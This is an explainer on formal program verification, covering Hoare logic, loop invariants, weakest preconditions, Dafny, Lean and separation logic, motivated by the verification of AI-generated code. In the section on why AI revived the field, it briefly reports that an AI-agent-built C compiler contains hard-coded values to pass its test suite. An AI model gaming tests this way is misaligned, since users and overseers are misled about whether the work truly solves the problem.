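# Formal specifications for verifying AI-generated code and agent actions

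## What does it mean to prove that a program is correct?

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must do. Computer scientists therefore call a program correct only with respect to a specification, and the same program can meet one specification and violate another. The subject goes back to the late 1940s, but for most of its history few people practiced it because proofs took experts years to write. It matters again now that AI models write a large share of new code. AI agents also take actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, and people can write formal specifications for those actions too.

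### Before and after

Suppose a program keeps a bank balance in whole pounds. Its state is the values of all its variables at one moment, say `balance = 100` and `amount = 30`. A command is a piece of code that takes the program from one state to another. The command `balance := balance - amount` subtracts the amount and stores the result as the new balance (`:=` means "becomes"), so it changes the state above to `balance = 70` and `amount = 30`.

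A specification of this command has two halves. The precondition is what must hold of the state before the command runs, and the postcondition is what must hold of the state after it has finished. Put the command between them and the result is a Hoare triple, which takes its name from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare:

```
{balance ≥ amount}  balance := balance - amount  {balance ≥ 0}
```

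The triple means that if the balance is at least the amount, and the command finishes, then the balance is at least zero afterwards. Subtracting `amount` from both sides of `balance ≥ amount` gives `balance - amount ≥ 0`, which is the claim about the new balance. This proves the triple for every pair of numbers that meets the precondition. If the balance is 20 and the amount is 30, the command produces −10, but the triple is still true because it only covers states that meet the precondition. Whoever runs the command is responsible for making sure the precondition holds.

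A program is partially correct if, whenever it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition and terminates, its final state satisfies the postcondition. It is totally correct if it also always terminates when started in such a state. A Hoare triple in its usual form covers only partial correctness, so a program that always loops forever satisfies every triple.

People can check a one-line proof by eye, but for anything longer they use a verifier, a tool that checks proofs mechanically. Dafny, one such tool, takes a program annotated with preconditions and postconditions and searches for the proof itself, with hints from the programmer when the search fails. In Lean and Rocq, somebody has to construct the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains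 that this check is the same whether a human or a machine constructed the proof. Gödel, Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no tool can automatically decide whether every program is correct, but a great deal of software can still be verified.

### Three tests and a fourth input

Most programmers convince themselves that code works by running it on examples. Here is a function in the language Java that computes the absolute value of a whole number, borrowed from a lecture by Vojdani (2026), *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*:

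```
static int abs(int i) { return (i < 0) ? -i : i; }
```

An absolute-value function in Java returns `-i` if the `int` `i` is negative and `i` otherwise. Tests on 7, −7 and 0 return the correct values, 7, 7 and 0, and exercise both branches of the code. But given −2147483648, the function returns −2147483648, which is negative. Java stores an `int` in 32 bits, so it can only hold numbers from −2147483648 to 2147483647. The correct answer, 2147483648, is one more than the maximum, so the result wraps around to −2147483648.

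Exactly one of the 4,294,967,296 possible inputs fails. A tester who tried a thousand random inputs would have about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of finding it. Real testers would do better because they know to try the largest and smallest values, and a modern computer could run all four billion cases. But a function of two such numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

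To prove the postcondition that the result is at least zero, we can consider two cases. If `i` is zero or positive, the result is `i`, so the postcondition holds. If `i` is negative, the result is `-i`, which is positive provided that it fits in 32 bits. It fits for every negative `i` except −2147483648, so the proof fails at that input and reveals the bug. Vojdani gives two repairs, which are to weaken the postcondition so that it allows the one negative result, or to add the precondition that `i` is not −2147483648. With the second repair, the same two cases cover all 4,294,967,295 remaining inputs.

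A proof covers every input that the precondition admits, whereas testing covers only a sample. But because a proof doesn't involve running the program, it holds only for the arithmetic that the prover assumed. The absolute-value function needs no precondition over the unbounded integers of mathematics, and Vojdani's verifier accepted a version of it over those integers. Only a test against the real Java code exposed the difference between them and Java's bounded integers.

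### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

On 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, Alan Turing gave a short talk on how to check that a program is right. *Checking a large routine* (Turing, 1949) starts with the addition of five four-digit numbers. If the person adding them writes down only the total, 26104, a checker has to redo the whole addition at one sitting because of the carries. If that person also records the sum of each column, the checker can check the columns separately (for example, 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29) and finish with one small addition.

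Turing wanted programmers to do the same for their programs by writing assertions about the states that the machine can reach at marked points. The checker could then verify each stretch between two points independently and in any order. Turing's example was a routine that computes the factorial of n using only addition. The claim for the whole routine was that if the machine starts with n in one storage line, it stops with the factorial of n in another. The starting condition is now called a precondition and the final one a postcondition. Turing also asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops, as evidence that it does stop. He noted in brackets that the factorial has to be less than 2⁴⁰ and that he had ignored this condition, so one of the earliest known program proofs ignores overflow.

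The talk had little effect. The printed version contained several transcription errors, which the computer scientists Morris and Jones did not correct until 1984. Wiedijk remarks in *A large routine* that few people know of the work even now. It is still relevant, though. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre proves the routine again in a modern verifier, with the precondition n ≥ 0 and the postcondition that the result equals the factorial of n.

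Robert Floyd arrived at the same idea eighteen years later. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021), a lecture that reproduces Turing's text, treats this as a rediscovery; Floyd himself credited Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) uses flowcharts, in which boxes hold commands and arrows show which command comes next. Floyd attached a proposition to every arrow and required each box to be checked separately. If the proposition on the arrow into a box is true, the proposition on the arrow by which control leaves must be true as well. By induction on the number of commands executed, if the first proposition holds at the start, each later one holds whenever the run reaches it, including the last one if the run ever reaches the exit. Floyd noticed that much of this could be automated. The programmer would have to supply propositions only at the entrances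 and at one point in each innermost loop, and a "verifying program" could fill in the rest and attempt the proof. Dafny's users work in much this way today.

Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* moved the method from flowcharts to the text of programs. The paper introduced the triple, written `P {Q} R` (now usually `{P} Q {R}`), along with an axiom for assignment and a few rules for combining proofs of a program's parts into a proof of the whole. Hoare used them to prove, in twelve lines, that a routine for division by repeated subtraction gives the right quotient and remainder, "provided that the program successfully terminates". He considered this proof, like all formal proofs, excessively tedious.

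Hoare's argument for proving programs correct was economic. Programmers at the time tested a program on particular cases until it seemed to work, then believed that it always would. This testing often took more than half the time of a project, and the errors it missed could lead to "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war". But Hoare also predicted that proofs of serious programs would not become common until far more powerful proof techniques existed, and that even then they would not be easy.

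### Why AI brought the idea back

That prediction held for half a century. The standard example of how much work a proof takes is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that researchers had verified by 2009. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann observes that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proof would, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs anyway.

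Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). AI agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and it could compile the Linux operating system, but nobody had verified it. De Moura adds that the compiler contains hard-coded values to satisfy the test suite. This problem was less severe when people wrote the code. An AI system that is trying to pass a known set of tests can do so without solving the general problem, but a proof that covers all inputs rules this out.

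Models have also made proofs much easier to produce, which is central to Kleppmann's argument. Proof writing suits language models unusually well because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again, so their tendency to invent plausible nonsense does little harm. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. He expected formal verification to go mainstream in the foreseeable future. Eleven months later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it had, but complained that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A month before that, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) had reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

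Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point in *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025), which *Communications of the ACM* published in June 2026. He argues that a language model produces the most likely answer, which is good enough for translation but not for software, because the chance of error compounds across modules. If each module is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, a system of *N* modules is correct with probability *p*ᴺ. At 99.9% per module, a system of a thousand modules has a 37% chance of being wholly correct, and one of five thousand has less than 1%. The 99.9% is only an illustration, and independence is a simplification, since modules from one model probably share their mistakes. Still, no realistic rate short of certainty seems likely to make a very large system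 wholly correct. Meyer's remedy is to let AI propose both code and specifications and have proof tools check at every step that the two agree.

Kleppmann and Meyer disagree about how much work remains for people. Kleppmann imagines programmers who state what they want and never look at the code, and he finds writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. Meyer considers formal requirements as hard to develop as programs, and thinks it practically impossible to get specification and code right in one go. Both can be right, because Kleppmann compares the specification with a proof and Meyer compares it with a program. A specification may well take a fraction of the effort that the seL4 proof took and still be about as hard to get right as an ordinary program. For AI-generated code, Meyer's comparison is more useful, because models are taking over the proofs.

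### Who writes what

"AI-verified code" can therefore mean several arrangements, depending on which of three jobs the model has done: the code, the proof or the specification.

A model may write code against a specification that a person has fixed. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) coined the word "vericoding" for this, to distinguish it from proving things about existing code. If the code violates the specification, no valid proof exists, and the verifier will not accept the code. A model may also write the proof, where its mistakes waste little more than time. However, no verifier can check whether the specification matches what somebody had in mind. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification services, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to the specification as proofs have become easier to produce.

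In an experiment that de Moura describes, a model did all three jobs. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean with minimal guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved a theorem that compressing any data, at any compression level, and decompressing the result returns the original data. The theorem has a precondition that the data be smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte). Compression doesn't require this limit. Claude needed some bound to complete the proof and chose one that was large enough, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have eliminated it. The proof is valid, but the theorem guarantees nothing for larger files, and a user would have to read the precondition to find that out.

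## How do the proof rules work, step by step?

A proof in Hoare's system follows the structure of the program. Each kind of command has its own rule, so a proof about a long program breaks into proofs about its parts, ending with single assignments, which need no further proof. For example, a small language might have five kinds of command: `skip` (which does nothing), assignment, sequence, `if` and `while`. It would have one rule for each, plus a sixth, called consequence, for applying ordinary logic within the proof.

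### The six rules

Since `skip` changes nothing, whatever holds before it also holds after it:

```
{P}  skip  {P}
```

The rule for assignment is almost as short:

```
{Q[x := e]}  x := e  {Q}
```

Here `Q[x := e]` means the postcondition `Q` with every `x` replaced by the expression `e`. Suppose `x` should equal 10 after the command `x := x + 3`. Replacing `x` with `x + 3` in `x = 10` gives `x + 3 = 10`, so `x` must be 7 before the command runs.

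The assignment rule works backwards, substituting `e` for `x` in the postcondition to get the precondition. Hoare explained that the new value of `x` is the old value of `e`, so anything that is to be true of `x` afterwards must already be true of `e`. Substituting in the precondition instead can give a false postcondition. For `x := x + 3`, it would turn the precondition `x = 7` into the postcondition `x + 3 = 7`, which puts `x` at 4 when it is really 10. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, derive a correct forward rule from Floyd's work, but it needs a name for the value that the assignment overwrites. From `x = 7` it gives "there is a *y* such that *y* = 7 and `x` = *y* + 3". This means `x = 10`, but every further assignment adds another "there is", whereas Hoare's rule only substitutes.

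The other rules have premises. Logicians write the premises above a line and the conclusion below it. To prove a sequence of two commands, find a condition `R` that the first command establishes and the second can start from:

```
{P} S₁ {R}      {R} S₂ {Q}
--------------------------
      {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}
```

For a conditional, prove that both branches reach the same postcondition. The first branch may assume that the test `B` came out true, and the second that it came out false:

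```
{P and B} S₁ {Q}      {P and not B} S₂ {Q}
------------------------------------------
       {P} if B then S₁ else S₂ {Q}
```

The proof by cases for the absolute-value function used this rule without naming it. In its first branch, `r := -i` has to establish `r ≥ 0`. The assignment rule asks for `-i ≥ 0`, but the conditional rule supplies `i < 0`. Over the unbounded integers the second formula implies the first, and the rule of consequence allows the swap:

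```
P implies P′      {P′} S {Q′}      Q′ implies Q
-----------------------------------------------
                   {P} S {Q}
```

A true triple stays true if you make its precondition stricter or its postcondition weaker. For example, a theorem that the Lean version of zlib restores data of every size would imply Claude's theorem about data below one gibibyte. The rule does not work in reverse, so the general theorem does not follow from Claude's.

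Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many passes a loop will make. The rule gets around this with a loop invariant `I`, a statement that is true before the first pass and that each pass preserves:

```
       {I and B} S {I}
------------------------------
{I} while B do S {I and not B}
```

If one pass preserves `I`, so does any number of passes, and the loop stops only when its test `B` is false. This version of the rule gives partial correctness. For total correctness, the prover must also find a quantity that every pass decreases and that cannot decrease forever.

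### Adding the numbers from 1 to n

The following program adds the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```
s := 0; i := 0;
while i ≠ n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)
```

The postcondition is `s = n(n+1)/2`, the familiar formula for the sum. The precondition is simply `true`, which every state satisfies. For the invariant, take the postcondition and replace `n`, the end of the sum, with `i`, the point that the program has reached: `s = i(i+1)/2`. A run with `n = 4` looks like this:

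| Passes completed | `i` | `s` | `i(i+1)/2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns agree in every row. That is only one run, though, and the proof has to cover all of them.

**The invariant holds at the start.** We work backwards from `s = i(i+1)/2` through the two opening assignments. Substituting 0 for `i` gives `s = 0(0+1)/2`, and substituting 0 for `s` gives `0 = 0`. This is always true, so the assignments establish the invariant from any starting state.

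**Each pass preserves it.** The invariant must hold after the body `i := i + 1; s := s + i`. Going backwards through the second assignment replaces `s` with `s + i`, so the condition becomes `s + i = i(i+1)/2`. Going backwards through the first replaces `i` with `i + 1`:

```
s + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2
```

Before the pass, `s = i(i+1)/2` by the invariant, so the left side is `i(i+1)/2 + (i+1)`. Factoring out `i + 1` gives `(i+1)(i/2 + 1)`, which equals the right side.

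**The invariant gives the postcondition on exit.** The loop stops only when `i ≠ n` is false, so `i = n`. Replacing `i` with `n` in the invariant gives `s = n(n+1)/2`.

Programmers often write such a proof into the program itself, with a formula in braces at each point:

```
{true}
{0 = 0(0+1)/2}
s := 0;
{s = 0(0+1)/2}
i := 0;
{s = i(i+1)/2}
while i ≠ n do
    {s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≠ n}
    {s + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2}
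    i := i + 1;
    {s + i = i(i+1)/2}
    s := s + i
    {s = i(i+1)/2}
{s = i(i+1)/2 and i = n}
{s = n(n+1)/2}
```

Where two formulas with the same indentation appear on consecutive lines, the upper one implies the lower one, and the step uses the rule of consequence. The remaining steps use the rules for assignment, sequence and `while`. The `while` rule gives the formula just after the loop, which adds `i = n` because the test has failed. The proof does not require `n` to be positive. If `n` is −1, the loop runs forever, but the triple still holds because partial correctness only covers runs that terminate.

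Suppose a programmer or a model swaps the two commands in the body and writes `s := s + i; i := i + 1`. The same backward calculation requires `s + i = (i+1)(i+2)/2`. With `s = i(i+1)/2`, the left side is `(i² + 3i)/2` and the right side is `(i² + 3i + 2)/2`. They differ by exactly 1 for every `i`, so the proof fails. The program is indeed wrong, because it adds the numbers from 0 to `n − 1` and returns 6 when `n` is 4.

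A proof can also fail when the program is correct but the invariant is bad. The statement `i ≥ 0` is true at the start and every pass preserves it, but on exit it gives no information about `s`. The postcondition, `s = n(n+1)/2`, would be ideal on exit, but it is false at the start for most `n`. A usable invariant must be weak enough to hold at the start and strong enough to prove the postcondition on exit, and every pass must preserve it.

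### Weakest preconditions

Most of this work is mechanical. In Hoare's twelve-line 1969 proof of division, only two lines are facts of arithmetic, and the other ten apply a rule to earlier lines or to a command. The one inventive step was choosing the invariant `x = r + y × q`, where `x` is the number to divide, `y` the divisor, `q` the quotient so far and `r` what remains. When 17 is divided by 5, `r` goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 as `q` goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, and `r + 5q` is always 17.

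The Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, turned the mechanical part into a calculation. For a command `S` and a postcondition `Q`, the weakest precondition `wp(S, Q)` is the condition that holds in exactly those states from which `S` is guaranteed to finish in a state satisfying `Q`. It is "weakest" because it rules out no state that would have worked. A precondition in a Hoare triple only has to be sufficient, while Dijkstra's is also necessary. For commands without loops, a tool can compute it from the text of the program:

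```
wp(skip, Q)                  =  Q
wp(x := e, Q)                =  Q[x := e]
wp(S₁; S₂, Q)                =  wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q))
wp(if B then S₁ else S₂, Q)  =  (B implies wp(S₁, Q)) and
                                (not B implies wp(S₂, Q))
```

(The last line is the ordinary two-way case of a more general conditional in Dijkstra's paper.)

One of Dijkstra's own examples is a program that sets `m` to the larger of `x` and `y`. Its postcondition is `(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y`. Would the single command `m := x` do? Substituting `x` for `m` gives

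```
(x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y
```

The first two parts are always true, so the weakest precondition is `x ≥ y`. The command is right in exactly those states, so it is wrong if, say, `x` is 3 and `y` is 8. By the same calculation, `m := y` is right exactly when `y ≥ x`. Dijkstra used these two conditions as the tests for the two branches, and so derived the program from its specification. The weakest precondition of `if x ≥ y then m := x else m := y` simplifies to `true`, so this program works from every state.

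To verify a triple `{P} S {Q}`, a tool can compute `wp(S, Q)` and check that `P` implies it. This implication is called a verification condition, a logical formula that contains no program code and whose truth guarantees that the program meets its specification. For the bank withdrawal, it is "`balance ≥ amount` implies `balance - amount ≥ 0`".

Loops do not fit this scheme so neatly. Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop as the condition that, for some number *k*, the loop finishes within *k* passes in a state satisfying `Q`. This amounts to a separate formula for every *k*, and a tool has no general method for boiling them all down to one formula that it can check. Verifiers therefore ask the programmer to annotate each loop with an invariant `I`. As the lecture notes for Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* set out, the loop then produces conditions for entry,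 for exit and for the body. For the summation program they are:

```
entry:  true implies 0 = 0(0+1)/2
body:   s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≠ n  implies  s + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2
exit:   s = i(i+1)/2 and i = n  implies  s = n(n+1)/2
```

These are the same checks as in the proof by hand, but now a program can generate them. Somebody still has to supply the invariant. Dijkstra thought that writing a conditional had become fairly straightforward, but that writing a loop still required "invention". When a language model writes code for this kind of verifier, inventing invariants is a large part of its work.

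### From Dafny to the solver

In Dafny the program looks like this:

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i != n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    decreases n - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The precondition follows `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. The second `invariant` line is the invariant from the proof by hand. The lines `requires n >= 0`, `invariant i <= n` and `decreases` are there only because Dafny normally checks that the loop ends as well. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives almost the same program but with the test `i < n`. When that loop stops, the test establishes only that `i ≥ n`, so the invariant `i ≤ n` is also needed to prove that `i` equals `n`.

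Dafny does not produce the verification conditions directly. It first translates the program into a simpler language called Boogie, which is designed for verification. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show how such a translation gets rid of a loop:

```
assert the invariant
havoc s, i            (give them arbitrary values)
assume the invariant
if i ≠ n:   run the body once; assert the invariant; stop here
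otherwise:  carry on after the loop
```

The verifier must prove every `assert` but may use an `assume` without proof. After the `havoc`, `s` and `i` could have any values that satisfy the invariant, so a single pass through the body stands for every possible pass. After the loop, the verifier can therefore use only the invariant and the fact that the loop test is false to reason about `s` and `i`. Dafny may reject a newcomer's obviously correct program, often because the invariant leaves out something the newcomer considered too obvious to write down.

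*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche et al., 2025) describes the remaining steps. Boogie computes the verification condition and sends its *negation* to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, usually Z3. The solver looks for values that make a formula true, using built-in methods for arithmetic, arrays and so on. For the loop body, it looks for an `s`, an `i` and an `n` such that `s = i(i+1)/2` and `i ≠ n`, but `s + (i+1)` differs from `(i+1)(i+2)/2`. If it establishes that no such values exist, the condition holds for all values, and Dafny reports success.

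Such values exist for the version with the swapped commands, for example `s = 0`, `i = 0` and `n = 4`. A single pass leaves `s` at 0 and `i` at 1, but the invariant requires `s` to be 1.

Sometimes the solver finds neither a counterexample nor a proof. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALGOVERI* that the formulas can fall outside the range a solver can always decide, so the solver may run forever or return "unknown". Dafny then rejects the program even though it may be correct. The usual remedy is to add hints, such as an `assert` partway through the code, which the solver proves first and can then use, or a lemma with its own proof. The compiler removes these hints, so they don't slow the program down. Finding the right hint can be frustrating because a failed attempt reveals little about what went wrong and, as Bakšys and colleagues note, rewording a formula can change the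 outcome.

### Proofs that a kernel checks

A Dafny user never sees a finished proof, because there isn't one to see. Bakšys and colleagues call this the fundamental difference from Lean and Rocq, in which a proof is an object that somebody has to construct. A tiny theorem in Lean, modelled on one of Tan's, shows how this works:

```
theorem swap_sides (x y : Nat) (h : x = y) : y = x := h.symm
```

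In Lean, a statement is a type (as "whole number" is a type), and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The theorem assumes `h`, a proof that `x = y`. The expression `h.symm` reverses the equality, so its type is `y = x`, which is the theorem's conclusion. Lean would reject `h` alone as the proof because its type is `x = y`.

For longer proofs, people and models write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases". Lean runs the tactics to build the full expression, called a proof term. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, then checks that the term has the right type, however the tactics produced it.

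Zhao and colleagues give one program with its complete proof in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. The program searches a sorted list for the position of the first element that is at least as large as a target. The Dafny version is a loop with three invariants and a single `assert`. One invariant is that every element before the current position is smaller than the target. The Lean version is a function that calls itself on the next position and takes as an input a proof that every earlier element is smaller than the target. Each time it calls itself, it has to supply a new proof that covers one more element. This is the same invariant in another form, but Z3 does the reasoning for the Dafny version, while the Lean author writes out the cases and picks a tactic for each.

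The difference in work can be large. The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that 21*n* + 4 and 14*n* + 3 never have a common factor greater than 1. When Bakšys and colleagues stated it in Dafny, the verifier accepted it with an empty proof. A Lean proof by the AI system Seed-Prover applies Euclid's algorithm explicitly, rewriting 21*n* + 4 as (14*n* + 3) + (7*n* + 1) and then 14*n* + 3 as 2(7*n* + 1) + 1, which leaves a greatest common divisor of 1.

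But Lean has automation too. On 244 competition and undergraduate problems, Dafny proved 95 (38.9%) without any help, and `grind`, Lean's most powerful automated tactic, proved 79 (32.4%), including 12 that Dafny had failed on. The comparison slightly favors Dafny because its run took basic properties of functions such as the greatest common divisor as axioms, whereas Lean's mathematical library builds such functions from first principles.

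Lean's users do extra work, but their proofs depend on much less software. Dafny's users rely on the translation to Boogie, Boogie itself and Z3, all of which are large programs. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, report that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier, which can let it accept a false claim. To show that such bugs are avoidable, they wrote a generator of verification conditions for a part of Dafny that includes loops, arrays and methods that call each other. They then proved in HOL4, a proof assistant in the same family as Lean and Rocq, that a program meets its specification whenever the generated conditions hold. The two styles can therefore be combined, with a Dafny programmer still writing `invariant` lines and a kernel checking the reasoning behind them.

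### Calling a procedure

Verifiers treat a procedure's precondition and postcondition as a contract. They verify the body against the contract once. At each call, they prove that the precondition holds and then assume the postcondition, without looking at the body. Going through every body at every call would quickly make the proof of a large program unmanageable.

Take a caller that uses the summation method:

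```
var a := SumTo(10);
assert a == 55;
```

Dafny has to prove that 10 ≥ 0, after which it may assume that `a` equals 10 × 11 / 2, and the assertion follows. In general, if the contract has precondition `P` and postcondition `Q`, and the caller wants `R` to hold after the call, then the caller must establish:

```
P  and  for every possible result r:  Q(r) implies R(r)
```

Here, that means 10 ≥ 0 and, for every *r*, if *r* = 10 × 11 / 2 then *r* = 55. A call to `SumTo(-3)` fails the first condition, and Dafny reports the error at the call, where the mistake is. Hoare published a general form of this rule for calls in 1971, which also handles variables that the procedure changes.

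The main benefit, which Hoare noted in 1969, is that a proof about a subroutine can serve "as a lemma" in the proof of any program that calls it, and a programmer can replace the subroutine with any other that meets the same specification. If an AI model rewrites `SumTo` to compute `n * (n + 1) / 2` without a loop, Dafny has to verify the new body, but every proof about a caller remains valid.

The drawback is that a caller's proof can use only what the contract states. Suppose the `ensures` line were only `s >= 0`. The method would still return 55 for an input of 10, and Dafny would still verify the method, but it could not prove the caller's assertion `a == 55` because the contract would allow `SumTo(10)` to return any non-negative number.

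The verifier handles procedures that call themselves the same way. While proving the body, it assumes that the inner calls meet the contract. Hoare, quoted by Apt and Olderog, described this as using "the desired conclusion as a hypothesis". The reasoning isn't circular, because a run that finishes has a finite number of levels of nested calls. The innermost call makes no further calls, so its correctness doesn't depend on the assumption, and the correctness of the calls around it then follows one level at a time.

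### Pointers and separation logic

A contract also has to settle what a procedure leaves alone. With simple variables this is easy, since a tool can read off which ones the code assigns to. Pointers make it hard. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell, and two pointers may hold the same address. Write `[p]` for the contents of the cell at address `p`, and consider this triple:

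```
{[q] = 5}  [p] := 7  {[q] = 5}
```

The triple is false if `p` and `q` hold the same address, because `[q]` is then 7 afterwards. A naive use of the assignment rule still "proves" it, because the postcondition doesn't mention `[p]` and so the rule leaves the postcondition unchanged. Hoare listed pointers among the features that "present real difficulty". One fix is to add the condition `p ≠ q`, but a program with 100 pointers has 4,950 pairs of them, so these conditions would soon make up most of the specification.

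Around 2000, John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic to deal with this. Its main addition is a new kind of "and". The formula `P * R` means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one of which satisfies `P` and the other `R`. Triples also become stricter, in that a command may touch only the cells that its precondition describes and any that it creates itself. Together these justify the frame rule:

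```
       {P} C {Q}
-----------------------
{P * R} C {Q * R}
```

The frame rule applies as long as `C` doesn't assign to any variable that `R` mentions. For example, the assertion `p ↦ 5` describes memory that consists of one cell, at address `p`, containing 5. The command `[p] := 7` turns `p ↦ 5` into `p ↦ 7`. By the frame rule, it also turns `p ↦ 5 * q ↦ 5` into `p ↦ 7 * q ↦ 5`. The `*` already requires `p` and `q` to be different addresses, so the proof doesn't need a separate condition for that. A proof about a procedure can therefore describe only the cells that the procedure uses and still be valid inside a program with millions of others.

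## Why can the proof rules be trusted?

A proof in Hoare's system is a text, and whether a step is valid depends only on the lines before it, so proving a program correct doesn't require running it. Yet the proof's conclusion is about what the program will do when it runs. A theorem called soundness links the proof to the program's behavior, and stating it requires separate definitions of a true triple and a provable one.

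### Truth and provability

The truth of a triple depends on runs. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, treats a command as a relation between the state in which a run starts and the state in which it ends. For the small language with five kinds of command, the relations are:

- `skip` ends in the state in which it started.
- `x := e` ends in the same state, except that `x` now has the value that `e` had at the start.
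- `S₁; S₂` leads from one state to another if `S₁` leads from the start to some intermediate state and `S₂` leads from there to the end.
- `if B then S₁ else S₂` does what `S₁` does if `B` is true at the start, and what `S₂` does otherwise.
- `while B do S` leads from one state to another if some number of passes through `S` does, with `B` true before every pass and false at the end.

A triple `{P} S {Q}` is *true* if, whenever `S` starts in a state satisfying `P` and terminates, the final state satisfies `Q`. It is *provable* if it is the last line of a finite list in which every line is an instance of the `skip` or assignment rule, follows from earlier lines by one of the other rules, or is a fact of logic or arithmetic used in applying the rule of consequence.

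Being true and being provable are very different properties of a triple. Whether the triple for the summation program is true depends on infinitely many runs, which nobody could check one by one, but its proof fits on a page.

No state satisfies `0 = 1`, so the triple `{true} S {0 = 1}` is true exactly when `S` never finishes, whatever state it starts in.

Soundness means that every provable triple is true. The converse, that every true triple is provable, is called completeness.

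### The soundness proof

Apt and Olderog date the first soundness proof for Hoare's rules to 1974, and Winskel gives a full version in *The axiomatic semantics of IMP*. The soundness proof shows that each rule leads from true premises only to true conclusions. In any proof that uses the rules, the first line is true and each later line is true because the lines it depends on are true, so by induction the last line is true.

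**Assignment.** The formula `Q[x := e]` is true before `x := e` exactly when `Q` is true after it, because evaluating either one involves the same calculation. For example, the command could be `y := x + 1`, with the postcondition `x + y > z` and starting values `x = 2` and `z = 4`. Before the command, the substituted formula `x + (x + 1) > z` becomes 2 + 3 > 4. Afterwards, `y` is 3, so the postcondition also becomes 2 + 3 > 4.

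For the **sequence** rule, suppose `{P} S₁ {R}` and `{R} S₂ {Q}` are true. If `S₁; S₂` starts in a state satisfying `P` and finishes, the state after `S₁` satisfies `R`, so the final state satisfies `Q`. The rule for `if` is justified in the same way, with one case for each branch.

**Consequence.** If the start state satisfies `P`, it satisfies the weaker `P′`. The final state then satisfies `Q′`, and therefore `Q`.

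**While.** Suppose the premise `{I and B} S {I}` is true. Every run of the loop that finishes makes some number *k* of passes, so it is enough to prove the following for every *k*:

> If the loop starts in a state satisfying `I` and finishes after exactly *k* passes, its final state satisfies `I and not B`.

For *k* = 0, the loop finishes without a single pass, which happens only if `B` is false at the start. The state doesn't change, so `I` still holds and `B` is still false.

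Now assume the statement for *k*, and take a run that starts in a state satisfying `I` and finishes after *k* + 1 passes. It makes at least one pass, so `B` is true at the start. The first pass is therefore a finishing run of `S` from a state satisfying `I and B`, and by the premise it ends in a state satisfying `I`. The rest of the run is a run of the same loop that starts in a state satisfying `I` and finishes after *k* passes. By assumption, its final state satisfies `I and not B`, which completes the induction.

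A run that never finishes has no final state, so there is nothing to prove about it. (The rule for total correctness needs its own soundness proof.)

Proofs like this are easy to follow but also easy to get slightly wrong. In Gordon's version of the `while` case, the premise concludes that the invariant holds before the pass through the loop, instead of after it. As printed, the premise is trivially true and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A human reader corrects the slip without noticing, but a proof checker would reject the step.

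Gordon points out that a soundness proof increases confidence in the rules only as far as one believes its description of what commands do. In the small language, evaluating an expression doesn't change any variables. Suppose instead that an expression could contain a command, as in `x := (y := 1; 2)`, which sets `y` to 1 and then gives `x` the value 2. The assignment rule would "prove" that if `y = 0` holds before this command, it still holds afterward, because `x` doesn't occur in `y = 0`. Real languages have many such features, and Gordon cites Ligler, who found six ways the assignment rule fails for Algol 60.

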